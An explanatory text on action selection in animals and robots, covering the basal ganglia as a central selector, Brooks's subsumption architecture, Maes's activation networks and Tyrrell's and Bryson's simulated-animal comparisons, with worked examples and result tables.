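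To measure persistence in the full model, Prescott and colleagues activated one action, then slowly raised the salience of a rival. Persistence varied with both dopamine and salience. When persistence was strongest, the rival needed 176% of the current action's salience to take over. At that level, an animal eating with a salience of 0.40 would keep eating until a rival, even a threat, reached 0.70.

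### Too little and too much dopamine

Dopamine changes the contest without changing the saliences. In the original three-action example, without the thalamic loop, the outputs are:

| Dopamine level λ | Eat | Drink | Escape | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.57 | no action |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.48 | eating only |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.34 | eating, with drinking 74% released |

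Without dopamine, the output for eating is above the resting level of 0.17, so the animal stays still even though eating has a salience of 0.7. The output is higher because focused inhibition from the D1 neurons for eating falls from 0.64 to 0.50, while the shared excitation rises from 0.54 to 0.61. The excitation rises because the D2 neurons become more active and suppress the external pallidum, which then inhibits the subthalamic nucleus less.

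High dopamine has the opposite effects, and the circuit begins to release a second action. If drinking has a salience of 0.5 instead of 0.4, the circuit fully releases both eating and drinking at λ = 0.5, and the two commands reach the muscles at the same time.

The effect of dopamine loss in this model resembles Parkinson's disease, in which patients have trouble starting movements. Redgrave and colleagues note that particularly strong stimuli can overcome this immobility. In the equations, too, higher salience partly compensates for the missing dopamine. At λ = 0.1, eating has an e of only 0.39 when its salience is 0.7, but 0.82 when its salience is 1.

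Prescott and colleagues tested the full model, including the thalamic loop, in 500,000 simulated contests between two actions, covering all combinations of salience in steps of 0.01 at 50 dopamine levels. The model selected nothing at the lowest dopamine levels. Between 0.04 and 0.15, it mostly released actions only partially. From 0.15 upward, most contests ended in clean selection, with one action fully released and the other fully blocked. This outcome was most common at about 0.22. The model began to fully release both actions at 0.25, but 55% of contests still ended in clean selection at 0.5.

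Too much dopamine can also weaken persistence. When the circuit releases several actions at once, they inhibit one another's parts of the thalamus, so the current action loses some of its feedback and a competing action can interrupt it more easily. The circuit therefore works well only within a limited range of dopamine levels, and an animal outside this range could fail to finish what it starts even if its saliences were correct.

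### The case for a central switch

Redgrave and colleagues argued in part in 1999 that a central switch reduces the number of long connections needed between distant brain regions from n(n − 1) to 2n. In the 2001 model, every subthalamic unit excites every output unit and every unit in the external pallidum, which makes 200 connections for ten channels, but these connections are short. Redgrave and colleagues proposed that the basal ganglia use densely connected networks internally because such networks switch well, and that this arrangement spares the rest of the brain from needing such dense wiring.

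They also argued that a separate circuit for selection makes the control system more modular, so evolution or learning can improve the feeding system without accidentally changing when the animal stops to drink. In a network where selection emerges from the same connections that control movement, any change to one may disturb the other.

The biological evidence is less direct. All vertebrate groups appear to have basal ganglia, and the striatum takes up roughly the same share of the forebrain in each, even though the cortex grew enormously in mammals. Redgrave and colleagues suggest that the number of competing systems may have increased without the switch having to grow in proportion. Rats that have lost their cortex can still eat, groom, mate and defend themselves, but damage to the relevant parts of the basal ganglia seriously impairs these behaviors.

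More evidence comes from drugs that remove the output nuclei's inhibition of the superior colliculus, a midbrain area that turns the head toward stimuli. A treated rat seems unable to resist turning toward anything that touches its whiskers and biting it if possible, and it doesn't get used to repeated touches. Its movements remain well coordinated, which suggests that the basal ganglia control whether the rat bites, while other circuits coordinate the movements.

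Redgrave and colleagues limit the proposed role of the basal ganglia to resolving conflicts between systems that are far apart in the brain. They expect selection to occur throughout the brain, much of it without a central switch. Some invertebrate circuits, for example, switch between patterns of movement after a small change in input, although no component is dedicated to switching.

Several contests may take place within the basal ganglia. Redgrave and colleagues propose that one region chooses a general goal such as feeding, another chooses an action that serves it, and a third chooses the movements. These contests need to be coordinated. In *Integration of navigation and action selection functionalities in a computational model*, Girard, Filliat and colleagues gave a simulated animal one copy of the circuit for selecting acts such as eating and another for choosing between 36 directions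 of travel. When the first copy selects an act, its subthalamic nucleus excites the outputs of the second, which stops the animal from walking away. The first copy selects only one act, but the second averages all sufficiently released directions, so the same basic circuit can blend options as well as choose one.

### Vigor and learning as alternative explanations

Some researchers doubt that the basal ganglia choose actions at all. One alternative is that the basal ganglia set the vigor (speed and force) of a movement after another part of the brain has chosen it. In a 1995 model by Contreras-Vidal and Stelmach, which Prescott, Gurney and Redgrave describe, the output of the basal ganglia starts an arm movement and sets its overall speed. Stronger input makes the movement faster, as in experiments that stimulate the striatum, and removing dopamine slows or prevents it. Another alternative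 is that the basal ganglia train the cortex, which eventually acts without them. In 1997 Carelli, Wolske and West found that striatal neurons active while rats learned to press a lever stopped firing once the rats had practiced it well. If those neurons chose each press, they should have kept firing.

Defenders of the selection view can accept much of this evidence. A partly released action is weak in the 2001 model and both weak and slow in the 2024 robot version. Slowness after dopamine loss therefore fits both theories. A better test is whether interfering with the basal ganglia changes which action an animal performs when its needs and surroundings stay the same. The finding that rats bit whatever touched their whiskers supports selection, although the drugs may have affected the midbrain in ways that normal basal ganglia activity does not. As for the lever, Prescott and colleagues suggested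 in 2006 that practice may join several movements into one larger unit, so that the basal ganglia select the whole sequence instead of each part. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute unless researchers can identify the larger unit independently.

If the vigor theory is right, the output Y sets speed, and the choice happens elsewhere, perhaps through mutual inhibition in the cortex. The 2001 circuit would still be a working selector that engineers could build and test, but its resemblance to the brain would no longer be evidence that evolution produced a central arbiter. Engineers would have to justify such an arbiter by its performance alone. If the basal ganglia mainly train the cortex, they would be a better model for systems that compare options while learning and later act from habit.

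## Brooks's subsumption architecture

In the mid-1980s Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, began building mobile robots with no central arbiter. Most robot controllers of the time were a chain of parts that sensed the world, built a map, made a plan and drove the motors in turn, so the robot could do nothing until every part worked. *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) divides the controller by behavior instead. Each layer links sensing to acting and adds a behavior, such as avoiding obstacles or wandering around. The designer builds and debugs the lowest layer first, then adds the next without altering it. A higher layer can override, or "subsume", parts of a lower one, and the designer decides which layer overrides which when wiring them together.

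### State machines, wires and nodes

A layer consists of small modules. Each module is a finite-state machine, which is always in one of a short list of states and moves between them by fixed rules. Brooks added timers and a few stored values to these machines. No module in the first robot needed more than eight states. The modules share no memory, run at their own pace, and send each other messages over wires. Each input holds only the newest message, so a message is lost if the module hasn't read it before the next one arrives.

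Brooks's Avoid module shows how such a machine works. It waits until it has received both a desired heading and a force, which represents the combined push of all nearby obstacles, and then adds the two. If the resulting movement would take at least a second, Avoid sends a movement command. In either case, it then goes back to waiting.

Layers interact through two kinds of node, which differ in what happens to the lower layer's message:

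- A suppression node sits where a wire enters a module. A message from the higher layer goes into the module in place of the usual one, and the node blocks the usual wire for a set time.
- An inhibition node sits where a wire leaves a module. A message from the higher layer blocks the output for a set time, and nothing replaces it.

Brooks's robot had three layers. The lowest avoids contact with objects, the second wanders and the third explores. Its main overrides were these:

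| Place | Usual message | Overriding message | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input of Turn, which turns the robot | Runaway's command to flee from obstacles | Avoid's command | The robot follows a chosen heading, bent around obstacles |
| Heading input of Avoid | Wander's random heading | Pathplan's heading toward a goal | The robot explores instead of wandering |
| Output of Wander | Wander's random heading | A signal from Whenlook | The robot stays put while it looks for a goal |

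Runaway belongs to the lowest layer, Avoid and Wander to the second, and Pathplan and Whenlook to the third. A message from the higher layer takes precedence whenever it arrives. The nodes don't measure how important a message is, so the architecture needs no salience or common currency.

The time constant of a node determines how long an override outlasts the message that caused it. In the 1986 design, one command from Avoid blocked Runaway's commands for 20.0 units of time. A long constant makes the higher layer's control persist, but it keeps the lower layer blocked if the higher one breaks down. In *A Robot that Walks; Emergent Behaviors from a Carefully Evolved Network*, Brooks (1989) used a shorter constant of two clock ticks, or 0.08 seconds. A higher layer then has to keep sending messages to stay in control, and the lower layer regains control of the wire almost as soon as they stop.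 The 1989 version also added a "default" node, which works like a suppression node except that the original wire takes precedence over the new one.

### An obstacle on the way to a goal

After the robot has stood idle for a few seconds, Whenlook inhibits Wander and starts a search for a corridor of free space. When the search finds one, Pathplan sends Avoid a heading toward the far end, which replaces any heading from Wander.

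A box now stands two meters away, 30 degrees to the left of the robot's path. Suppose the goal pulls the robot forward with a force of 1 and the box pushes it away with a force of 1/d², where d is the distance to the box in meters. The box then pushes with a force of 0.25, with components of 0.22 backward and 0.125 to the right. Adding the goal's pull gives a net force of 0.78 forward and 0.125 to the right, so Avoid sends Turn a heading 9 degrees to the right of the goal. If the box were in the same direction but only 1.25 meters away, the heading would be 36 degrees to the right.

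Turn carries out Avoid's command instead of Runaway's and passes the forward part of the movement to the Forward module. If someone steps directly in front of the robot, the lowest layer's Collide module sends Forward a halt message. No higher layer overrides that wire, so the robot stops even though exploring takes priority over avoiding. Another module adds up how far the robot has actually travelled and turned, and Pathplan uses the total to correct the heading after each detour. When the robot is close to the goal, Pathplan stops sending headings and the robot goes back to wandering.

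The architecture therefore combines two methods of selection. Pathplan and Wander compete under winner-take-all, but Avoid blends the pull of the goal with the push of the box. Blending works here because a detour both avoids the box and leads to the goal. It fails when the goal lies behind a wall, which happened to Brooks's robot when its sonar misjudged a distance. Once the wall pushes about as hard as the goal pulls, the sum is close to zero, so Avoid sends no command and the robot stands still. After a few seconds of idleness, Whenlook starts a search for another goal. This check on progress prevents lock-in, but it detects only standing still, not movement without progress.

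### Two goals of equal standing

Exploring and wandering have a natural order, because a robot with somewhere to go has no reason to wander, but hunger and thirst have no such order. Suppose the agent from the earlier example, which starts at the food with hunger at 0.60 and thirst at 0.59, has a feeding layer above a drinking layer. The feeding layer sends commands whenever hunger is above 0.20, and the drinking layer controls the agent the rest of the time.

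The agent takes 20 bites, which bring hunger down to 0.20 and thirst up to 0.79. If the water is beside the food, it then settles into one bite for every two sips, and its thirst slowly falls. If the water is two steps away, the agent never drinks, because one step toward the water raises its hunger to 0.21 and the feeding layer takes over. The agent walks back, takes one bite and sets out again. Each trip adds 0.03 to its thirst.

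A latch in the feeding layer, with the same thresholds of 0.60 and 0.20 as before, prevents this. The agent takes its 20 bites, walks to the water and takes 38 sips before hunger makes it return to the food. An agent with a fixed order of layers can therefore alternate steadily between two goals, provided the higher layer stays inactive for long enough.

However, a fixed order can't implement the rule "serve the larger need", because the feeding layer wins whenever it is active, even if thirst is greater. The designer could send the level of thirst to the feeding layer and have it turn off when thirst is greater, but the layer would then be comparing saliences itself. If every layer must receive the level of every other need, the number of connections grows as fast as it does under mutual inhibition.

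Fixed priority handles urgent interruptions better. An escape layer at the top would take control as soon as it detected the hawk, with no margin to overcome. Redgrave and colleagues point out that lower layers cannot interrupt higher ones. Brooks's halt wire and default node loosen this restriction, but the designer has to foresee each case that needs them.

### Allen, Herbert and Genghis

Brooks's first robot, Allen, used the three layers described above, and each added a visible behavior. With only the lowest layer running, Allen found an open space and stayed there until someone approached. Two people could herd it through doors and between rows of disk drives. The second layer made it set off in a new direction every ten seconds or so. With the third, it headed for distant parts of the room and still reached its goal after making detours around people who walked in front of it. It hit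 nothing in several hours of operation, although Brooks admitted that the people moving around it had taken care to move slowly.

The robot Herbert collected empty soda cans from people's desks. *A Colony Architecture for an Artificial Creature*, Jonathan Connell's 1990 report on Herbert, describes more than 40 independent behaviors running on 24 processors. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) explains that these behaviors sent each other no messages. Each one received signals from sensors and sent commands to a network of nodes that controlled the motors.

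Herbert nevertheless carried out a long sequence of actions in the right order:

1. A laser system finds a can, and the robot drives until its arm is lined up with it.
2. The wheels stop. The arm behaviors detect this from sensors on the wheels, and the arm begins to search.
3. Sensors on the hand locate the can, and the arm moves the hand until there is a finger on either side.
4. The can breaks an infrared beam between the fingers, and the hand closes.
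5. The closed hand triggers the arm to pull back.

No component stored this sequence. Each action changed the robot or its surroundings in a way that triggered the next one. So if a person put a can between Herbert's fingers, the hand closed and the arm pulled back without any search. The weakness of this method is that the same cue can have different causes. A robot's wheels are also stationary when someone is blocking its way, so the arm behaviors need input from other sensors to determine whether there is anything to reach for.

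Herbert behaved coherently without a central plan. But its behaviors were mostly stages of one job, and the state of the job usually determined which should run. Its success is therefore weak evidence that the same method could divide an animal's time among feeding, drinking and escape.

Brooks applied the architecture to walking in Genghis, a six-legged robot that weighed about a kilogram. Its full controller had 57 state machines, which he added in eight stages. The first 32 were enough for the robot to walk. One machine controlled when the legs lifted. A lifted leg swung forward by reflex, and another machine, which kept the sum of all the leg positions near zero, responded by moving the other legs backward. Those legs were on the ground, so the robot moved forward.

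Later stages improved the walk without changing the earlier machines. On a standard obstacle, machines that eased the pressure on heavily loaded legs reduced the variation in the robot's forward and backward tilt by 35%. Machines that switched off this correction when the robot tilted steeply brought the total reduction to 47%. The last two stages used heat sensors, first to let the legs lift only when something was moving nearby, and then to steer the robot toward it. Genghis could follow a slowly walking person, although none of its machines represented a person or the act of following. Because Genghis had only one task, it tested leg coordination much more than selection between goals.

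### The rat's defense system

The idea that the brain has layers is much older than Brooks's robots. The neurologist John Hughlings Jackson argued in 1884 that higher centers control the same movements as lower ones, in more complex combinations, and that damage to a higher center returns control to the one below. Prescott, Redgrave and Gurney (1999), in *Layered control architectures in robots and vertebrates*, compared Brooks's design with this kind of organization in vertebrates, using the rat's defenses against harm as their main example. Prescott and Redgrave (1996), in *Layered control architectures in natural and artificial systems*, had already worked through the example level by level:

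| Part of the brain | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Spinal cord and hindbrain | Reflexes to actual harm, such as pulling away from heat or blinking at a puff of air |
| Midbrain | Responses to threats at a distance: freezing when they are far off, fleeing when they are closer and attacking at short range |
| Amygdala | Learned fear of signals, such as a light that has come before a shock |
| Frontal cortex | Suppression of learned fears that no longer apply |

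The last level most closely matches a subsumption node. In experiments by Joseph LeDoux, rats learned to fear a tone that came with an electric shock. LeDoux then played the tone without the shock until, after several weeks, the rats stopped reacting to it. When he damaged part of their frontal cortex, the fear returned at full strength on the first trial. Apparently, the amygdala had kept the association while the cortex suppressed its output. Prescott and Redgrave note that this inhibition has to be continuous, as in Brooks's 1989 revision.

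Studies of animals that have lost their higher brain areas also support the idea of layers. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, a rat with only its hindbrain intact can produce parts of movements. If the midbrain is also intact, the rat can perform individual actions, and with the diencephalon, the region above the midbrain, it can put actions into motivated sequences. A robot with subsumption layers should degrade in much the same way.

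Brooks's architecture only partly matches the brain. A frightened rat startles more strongly at a sudden noise because the amygdala amplifies the reflex. Brooks's nodes can block or replace a message but can't amplify it. Higher brain areas also combine information from several senses, which Brooks tried to avoid doing in his robots.

A more important limit is that all the levels in this example serve the same purpose. A higher level can safely override a lower one because it has a better way of avoiding the same harm. Feeding and defense serve different purposes, and which should take priority changes from minute to minute. Prescott (2007), in *Forced Moves or Good Tricks in Design Space?*, therefore accepts fixed priority between levels of the brain but rejects it as an explanation of how adult vertebrates switch between feeding, defense and reproduction. Prescott and his colleagues argued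 in 1999 that vertebrates have a specialized selector for this switching in the basal ganglia, and that layered robots could use one too.

In at least one apparent exception, evolution seems to have given one behavior a fixed priority over all the others. Most fish have giant neurons in the brainstem, called Mauthner cells, that fire when the fish makes a fast escape turn. Removing them has only a mild effect on the turn. Prescott describes a proposal that their main function is to suppress competing commands, so that the fish loses no time resolving a conflict. A fixed priority may work better than comparing the options when a delay can be fatal.

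The selector does not always have to be in the basal ganglia. In *Is there an integrative center in the vertebrate brain-stem?*, Humphries, Gurney and Prescott (2005) point out that newborn rats can lap by their third day, before their basal ganglia are connected, and that rats with only a brainstem can still groom, feed and escape. They propose that the reticular formation, a network of neurons in the core of the brainstem, selects among these simpler behaviors. On this view, the vertebrate brain combines layers with at least two selectors.

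### Adding more layers

Redgrave and colleagues also object that the designer must fix the priorities in advance, which becomes harder as the robot gains behaviors. Course slides from MIT (2005) list the same drawback. Any two behaviors could conflict, and n behaviors form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so ten behaviors make 45 pairs and Herbert's 40 make 780.

Brooks conceded much of this. In 1990 he listed getting more than a dozen behavior modules to work together productively among the problems his approach still had to solve. *Challenges for Complete Creature Architectures* describes the 1986 scheme as having almost fixed priorities and states that nobody knew how well it or its successors would scale. Designers had no way to predict what conflicts would arise when they combined behaviors. Brooks wanted robots to be coherent, which included not switching rapidly between inconsistent behaviors, but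 he had no theory connecting coherence to the choice between fixed and changeable priorities.

Herbert shows that the number of behaviors alone is not decisive. Connell gave each module its own test of whether it applied to the current situation, and was less strict than Brooks about putting the modules in a single order. The MIT slides describe the result as a "soup" of layers instead of a stack. Most of the 780 pairs of behaviors need no ranking if the two behaviors are never active together or use different motors. Genghis avoided the problem differently, because 48 of its 57 machines were six copies of the same eight, one set for each leg.

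The objection is therefore strongest for robots with several independent goals. If a robot has to recharge, deliver packages and clean, all three goals may apply at once, and no test of the situation will leave only one active. The right order depends on the battery level, the deadlines and the state of the floor. A designer can add a special case for each combination, but then the priorities are effectively no longer fixed.

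Later tools changed how programmers handled priorities more than they changed the underlying mechanism. One criticism of the original architecture was that its programming language had no explicit way to state priorities, so they were implicit in the wiring. Leslie Kaelbling's 1988 language let programmers specify how a robot should choose between behaviors, then generated a controller with fixed priorities. Brooks's Behavior Language of 1990 also compiled programs into a subsumption network that had fixed priorities and was hidden from the programmer. It let programmers turn whole behaviors on and off, so a robot could change which behaviors were competing while their order stayed the same. Brooks designed the language so that it could also run Pattie Maes's activation networks, in which behaviors compete by their current level of activation.

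## Maes's activation network and Tyrrell's simulated animal

In an activation network, behaviors raise and lower one another's priority while the agent is running, so the designer doesn't have to rank them in advance. Maes (1989) proposed this design in *How to Do the Right Thing* to combine the goal pursuit and lookahead of planners, which are slow, with the speed of purely reactive controllers, which have no explicit goals.

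Each module in the network has a list of conditions that must be true before it can run, an add list of conditions it is likely to make true, and a delete list of conditions it is likely to make false. In an example from Maes's *Adaptive Action Selection* (1991), a robot's module for picking up a board can run if the board is within reach and the robot's hand is empty. The module's add list contains "board in hand", and its delete list contains both starting conditions.

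Every module also has an activation level, which works as its salience. Each condition that is true in the current situation activates the modules that need it, and each goal activates the modules that can achieve it, in proportion to the goal's strength. Goals that the agent has already achieved and should protect reduce the activation of modules that would undo them.

The modules then pass on fractions of their own activation through three kinds of link:

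| Link | From | To | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successor | A module that can run now | Modules whose missing conditions it would make true | Raises activation |
| Predecessor | A module that cannot run yet | Modules that could make its missing conditions true | Raises activation |
| Conflicter | Any module | Modules that would undo a condition it needs | Lowers activation |

After each cycle of spreading, the network runs the most active module whose conditions are all met and whose activation exceeds a threshold. If no module qualifies, the threshold drops by 10% and activation spreads again. After a module runs, its activation returns to zero.

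### An agent between water and food

Suppose an agent is standing beside water and can see food some distance away. Its hunger and thirst are both 0.6. It has three modules. One is for eating and needs food within reach, one is for walking to food and needs food in sight, and one is for drinking and needs water within reach.

Each goal adds its full strength to the module that achieves it, and each true condition adds 0.5. A module that cannot run passes an amount equal to its own activation back to its predecessors, and a module that can run passes an amount equal to half its activation forward to its successors. The threshold starts at 3.

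In the first cycle, eating gets 0.6 from hunger, walking gets 0.5 from the sight of food, and drinking gets 1.1 from thirst and the water together. In the second, the same inputs arrive again, and activation also spreads along the links. Walking reaches 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.6, because eating passes back its 0.6. Eating reaches 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.25 = 1.45, because walking passes forward half of its 0.5.

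| Cycle | Threshold | Eat (cannot run) | Walk to food | Drink | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.10 | no action |
| 2 | 2.70 | 1.45 | 1.60 | 2.20 | no action |
| 3 | 2.43 | 2.85 | 3.55 | 3.30 | walk to food |

The backward links give the network a simple form of planning. Walking satisfies no need, but it gains activation because eating depends on it. In this case, however, the agent chooses poorly, leaving the water without drinking although it is as thirsty as it is hungry and could have drunk at once. With a threshold of 1, it would have started to drink after the first cycle.

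### Tuning the network

Maes controls the network with five settings:

| Setting | Effect of a higher value |
|---|---|
| Threshold | Activation spreads for longer, so the choice is slower but looks further ahead |
| Weight of goals | The agent pursues its goals more and responds less to chance opportunities |
| Weight of the situation | The agent takes more of the opportunities around it |
| Weight of conflicts | The agent avoids undoing what it has achieved or still needs |
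| Mean activation | Past activation counts for more, so the agent persists longer but reacts more slowly |

In the example, a true condition counts as much as a need of 0.5. If it counted for only 0.1, nearby water would attract a hungry agent much less.

The last setting is the fixed mean to which the network scales all activations, a step the example left out. The three modules receive 2.2 units of new activation from outside in each cycle. If the mean is 0.5, they carry over 1.5 units from the previous cycle, so the new input outweighs them. If the mean is 2, they carry over 6 units, and a change in the agent's needs takes several cycles to show in their activations.

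Choosing these values by hand was difficult because changing one altered the effects of the others. Maes therefore added a second network whose nine modules adjust the values in the first. One module raises the mean activation when the agent dithers, jumping between goals for no good reason. Another lowers the mean when the agent ignores an important change. A third lowers the threshold in a deadlock, when activations have stopped changing and no module can act.

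In several applications, Maes started the first network with random settings and let the second network adjust them until it stopped making changes. The agent's choices improved until they met the second network's criteria. This is limited evidence, since the same criteria drove the adjustments. An independent measure of success would need a task with many conflicting needs and a way to score the agent's performance.

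### Tyrrell's simulated world

Tyrrell built such a task in 1993. Robots of the time could do little more than drive around, so he simulated an animal on a grid of 25 by 25 squares. The animal has to deal with 13 problems, and at each step it chooses one of 35 actions, most of which are moving or looking in one of eight directions.

The animal must keep up its levels of fat, carbohydrate, protein and water, regulate its temperature and stay clean. It must also avoid cliffs and other dangerous places, large animals that might trample it, and two kinds of predator. It can see at most three squares away, and it often misperceives what is there. At night it cannot see beyond its own square and is safest in its den. Some of the food and water is poisonous. If the animal strays too far from places it knows, it may not be able to find its way home.

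Each day lasts 500 steps, and the animal can live for at most ten days. Its health starts at 1, and it dies when its health reaches 0. Hunger reduces its health gradually, but a single attack by a predator can be fatal.

The measure of success is the number of times the animal mates before it dies. Mates wander through the world, and only half are receptive at any time. The animal has to reach one, court it and then mate. Survival matters only because it gives the animal more chances to mate.

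Luck has a large effect on the outcome. Under the drive model, in which the strongest need takes control, the animal mated 6.23 times on average, but the standard deviation was 6.26. Tyrrell therefore ran each mechanism about 1,650 times in each of four versions of the world, or 6,600 times in all, with a new random layout for every run. One variant changed how the animal perceives its surroundings, another made its navigation worse, and the third changed the reliability and side effects of its actions. The average numbers of matings were:

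| Mechanism | Standard world | Changed perception | Worse navigation | Changed movement | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-flow hierarchy | 8.09 | 3.61 | 8.16 | 13.38 | 8.31 |
| Drive model | 6.44 | 3.29 | 6.41 | 8.78 | 6.23 |
| Winner-take-all hierarchy | 6.69 | 3.48 | 6.48 | 7.79 | 6.11 |
| Lorenz's reservoirs | 2.39 | 1.40 | 2.48 | 4.58 | 2.71 |
| Activation network | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.25 |

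Lorenz's model produced the most single-minded behavior but scored less than half as much as the drive model. Its reservoirs fill according to how long a need has lasted, so their levels stopped matching the size of the need. As a result, the animal often kept pursuing the wrong goals.

### Why the activation network did badly

Tyrrell tried four versions of the network and traced most of its failures to the way it distributes activation from the goals. A goal activates only the modules that achieve it directly, such as eating, and these pass activation back to preparatory modules, such as walking to food. The activation that reaches a preparatory module carries no information about whether it came from one need or several.

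In this world, the animal has three ways of eating, one for each kind of food. Suppose none is possible yet, and each passes 0.6 back to the module for approaching food. All three inputs come from the same hunger, so they should count once, as 0.6. The module for exploring might also receive three inputs of 0.6, but from hunger, thirst and the need for a mate. Exploring could help with all three needs, so its total should be higher than 0.6. Adding the inputs gives approaching food 1.8, so it wins too often, while averaging them gives exploring only 0.6, so it loses too often.

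Maes's original rules divided activation among modules that shared a source or a goal. Tyrrell first removed the division by the number of receivers, which had put each way of eating at a disadvantage because hunger's activation was split among several of them. For the backward links, he eventually used the midpoint between the sum and the average. In the example, both modules would then get 1.2, which is too much for approaching food and arguably too little for exploring.

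The midpoint rule did not fix a second fault, which sent the agent away from the water. While eating is impossible, eating and walking to food strengthen each other. Drinking is already possible, so it is not part of such a loop. Tyrrell showed that the preparatory action becomes stronger than the immediately useful one within five cycles, whatever the strength of the goals and the weights. His simulated animal often walked toward one thing when it could have consumed another on the spot.

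This result depends on letting activation build up between cycles. Tyrrell describes scaling activations only after the network has chosen an action, while Maes describes scaling them in every cycle. If the activations in the example are scaled every cycle to a mean of 0.5, drinking stays ahead however many cycles follow. With a mean of 1, walking overtakes it in the fourth cycle. The feedback loop is therefore a weakness, but its strength depends on the mean used for scaling.

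The delete lists also matter. Of the 29 modules in Tyrrell's network, only five had any entries on their delete lists, and all five entries concerned the den. The water within reach was not on the delete list for walking to visible food. If it were, drinking would inhibit walking. With a conflicter link that passes on half of drinking's activation, drinking would have an activation of 3.30 and walking 1.90 after three cycles, so the agent in the example would drink. Tyrrell tried other lists and many settings, but none removed the faults he observed.

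Other problems are harder to blame on the implementation. Eating resets the eating module's activation to zero while competing modules keep some of theirs, so the animal is less likely to persist in eating. The sensors detect only whether a condition is true, so with a cutoff of 0.3, the network can't distinguish a food source worth 0.35 from one worth 0.95.

The network had worked on tasks that resembled planning, such as having a robot sand a board and then spray-paint itself. Most modules there are stages of one sequence, and backward links help order them. An animal with 13 problems usually has many possible actions from different sequences, and the network has to compare them fairly.

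### The free-flow hierarchy

The best mechanism in Tyrrell's test was the free-flow hierarchy, which came from two roboticists, Rosenblatt and Payton. Like Tinbergen's hierarchy, it runs from broad systems, such as getting food, down to single actions. In Tinbergen's hierarchy one node wins at each level, but in a free-flow hierarchy every node stays active and sends graded preferences for or against the nodes below it. Only the actions themselves compete in a winner-take-all contest.

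The benefit is clear when one system only needs to rule something out. Suppose there is a cliff just north of the animal and food to the west. If avoiding the cliff wins at the top level, the animal moves south, directly away from the cliff, and the food has no effect. In a free-flow hierarchy, the cliff counts against moving north and the food counts in favor of moving west, so the animal walks west. Tyrrell calls such an action a compromise candidate because it is the best action for all the systems together, even if it is not the best for any one of them.

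Delaying the choice also reduces the information needed at the top level. A winner-take-all hierarchy needs to have information about nearby food and water at the top to choose correctly between feeding and drinking, whereas in a free-flow hierarchy that information can enter lower down, at the actions it concerns.

The first version Tyrrell tested added up all the preferences and scored zero. Nearly every system produced preferences for moving somewhere, so the animal kept walking and hardly ever ate or mated. He then penalized preparatory actions for the time they would take and for the chance that an interruption would make them useless. He also made each action's activation a balance between its strongest preference and the sum of all its preferences, which he admits is "something of a fudge". The balance was needed because a node's inputs again didn't show whether they came from one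 need or several.

These repairs make the comparison with the activation network less fair than it looks from the scores. Both designs failed at first. Tyrrell spent about the same time tuning each mechanism, but he could add a new rule to the free-flow hierarchy without contradicting its design, which did not specify how to combine preferences. Maes had specified the activation network's rules exactly, and Tyrrell declined to change its central ideas.

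The winner-take-all hierarchy is a closer comparison because it had the same lower nodes, connections and penalties as the free-flow version. The free-flow version mated 36% more often on average, with an advantage ranging from 4% in the world with changed perception to 72% in the one with changed movement. Compromise does not explain all of the advantage, because the winner-take-all version also could no longer count preferences against an action.

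Tyrrell also cites observations by Lorenz as evidence that losing systems stay active in animals. A goose that wants grain from a person's hand but is afraid to take it may stretch out its neck and pull it back at once, so that the neck trembles. A cichlid fish that enters a rival's territory drives itself forward with its tail while its pectoral fins row backward. These movements blend two actions, but the blends are not obviously useful. By Redgrave and colleagues' criteria, the trembling neck is a fault because the losing action distorts the winning one.

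### Bryson's retest

Bryson, in *Hierarchy and Sequence vs. Full Parallelism in Action Selection*, took the opposite approach in the same simulated world. Her controller, Edmund, follows one branch of a hierarchy at a time and ignores the rest. The top level is a short list of drives ranked by priority, which Edmund rechecks every cycle. Each drive leads to a small plan whose steps are also ranked, and Edmund next runs the highest-ranked step whose conditions are met.

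The first version could only chase, court and mate. On average, it lived for less than half a day but mated slightly more than twice, about eight times as often as Tyrrell's best version of the activation network. An animal can therefore get a moderate score in this world by pursuing mates and neglecting everything else.

Bryson then added fleeing above mating, and going home, looking around, using resources and sleeping below it. After each turn, going home and looking around wait at least five cycles so that lower drives can act. Eating and drinking initially shared one entry, which dealt with whichever needed resource was available, so the fixed order did not have to rank hunger against thirst.

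At this stage, the animal scored about 65% as much as the free-flow hierarchy. Bryson improved it by watching where it went wrong. For example, it froze when it saw a cat-like predator and often died, so she stopped it from freezing in that case. She also tried random values for six thresholds in 4,400 runs, and the best set raised the score by another 25%. Her animal now beat the free-flow hierarchy in every world except the one with changed movement. She suspected that it was grazing too much there, so she split the shared entry for eating and drinking into its parts. The final results were:

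| World | Edmund | Free-flow | Edmund, scarce food | Free-flow, scarce food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.12 | 8.09 | 8.17 | 4.77 |
| Changed perception | 4.02 | 3.61 | 3.56 | 2.46 |
| Worse navigation | 9.67 | 8.16 | 10.79 | 4.56 |
| Changed movement | 11.23 | 13.38 | 10.74 | 12.53 |

With the original food supply, Edmund won in three worlds and lost in the fourth, where running and mating cost much less energy. Across all four worlds, its lead was not statistically significant. When food was scarce, Edmund had a clear overall lead, although it still lost in the fourth world.

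These results show that a simulated animal can do well in a dangerous world without weighing every need at every moment. They are weaker evidence that attending to one thing at a time is better, because some of the difference may come from tuning. Edmund's thresholds came from thousands of trials, while Tyrrell set his weights by hand.

Bryson puts more emphasis on how much simpler her design was. Edmund had 26 thresholds, and all but six took one of four standard values. The free-flow hierarchy had 264 weights, 75 of which were neither 1 nor −1. Programming the controller took her about six days. If the main difficulty is finding a good design, a mechanism that discards some information can perform better because its designer has less to get wrong.

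### How much a compromise gains

Neither experiment isolates the value of compromise, because the controllers also differed in other ways. Crabbe tested compromise more directly in simple scenarios, where it usually brought little benefit.

The predator that heads between two birds shows why. Suppose each bird is 10 steps from the predator and from the other bird. Each flies off at a random moment, after 20 steps on average. The predator needs to catch only one, and if its target leaves, it turns toward the other.

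| Plan | Chance of catching a bird |
|---|---|
| Run straight at one bird | 81% |
| Head between them for 5 steps, then choose | 80% |
| Head for the point midway between them, then choose | 79% |

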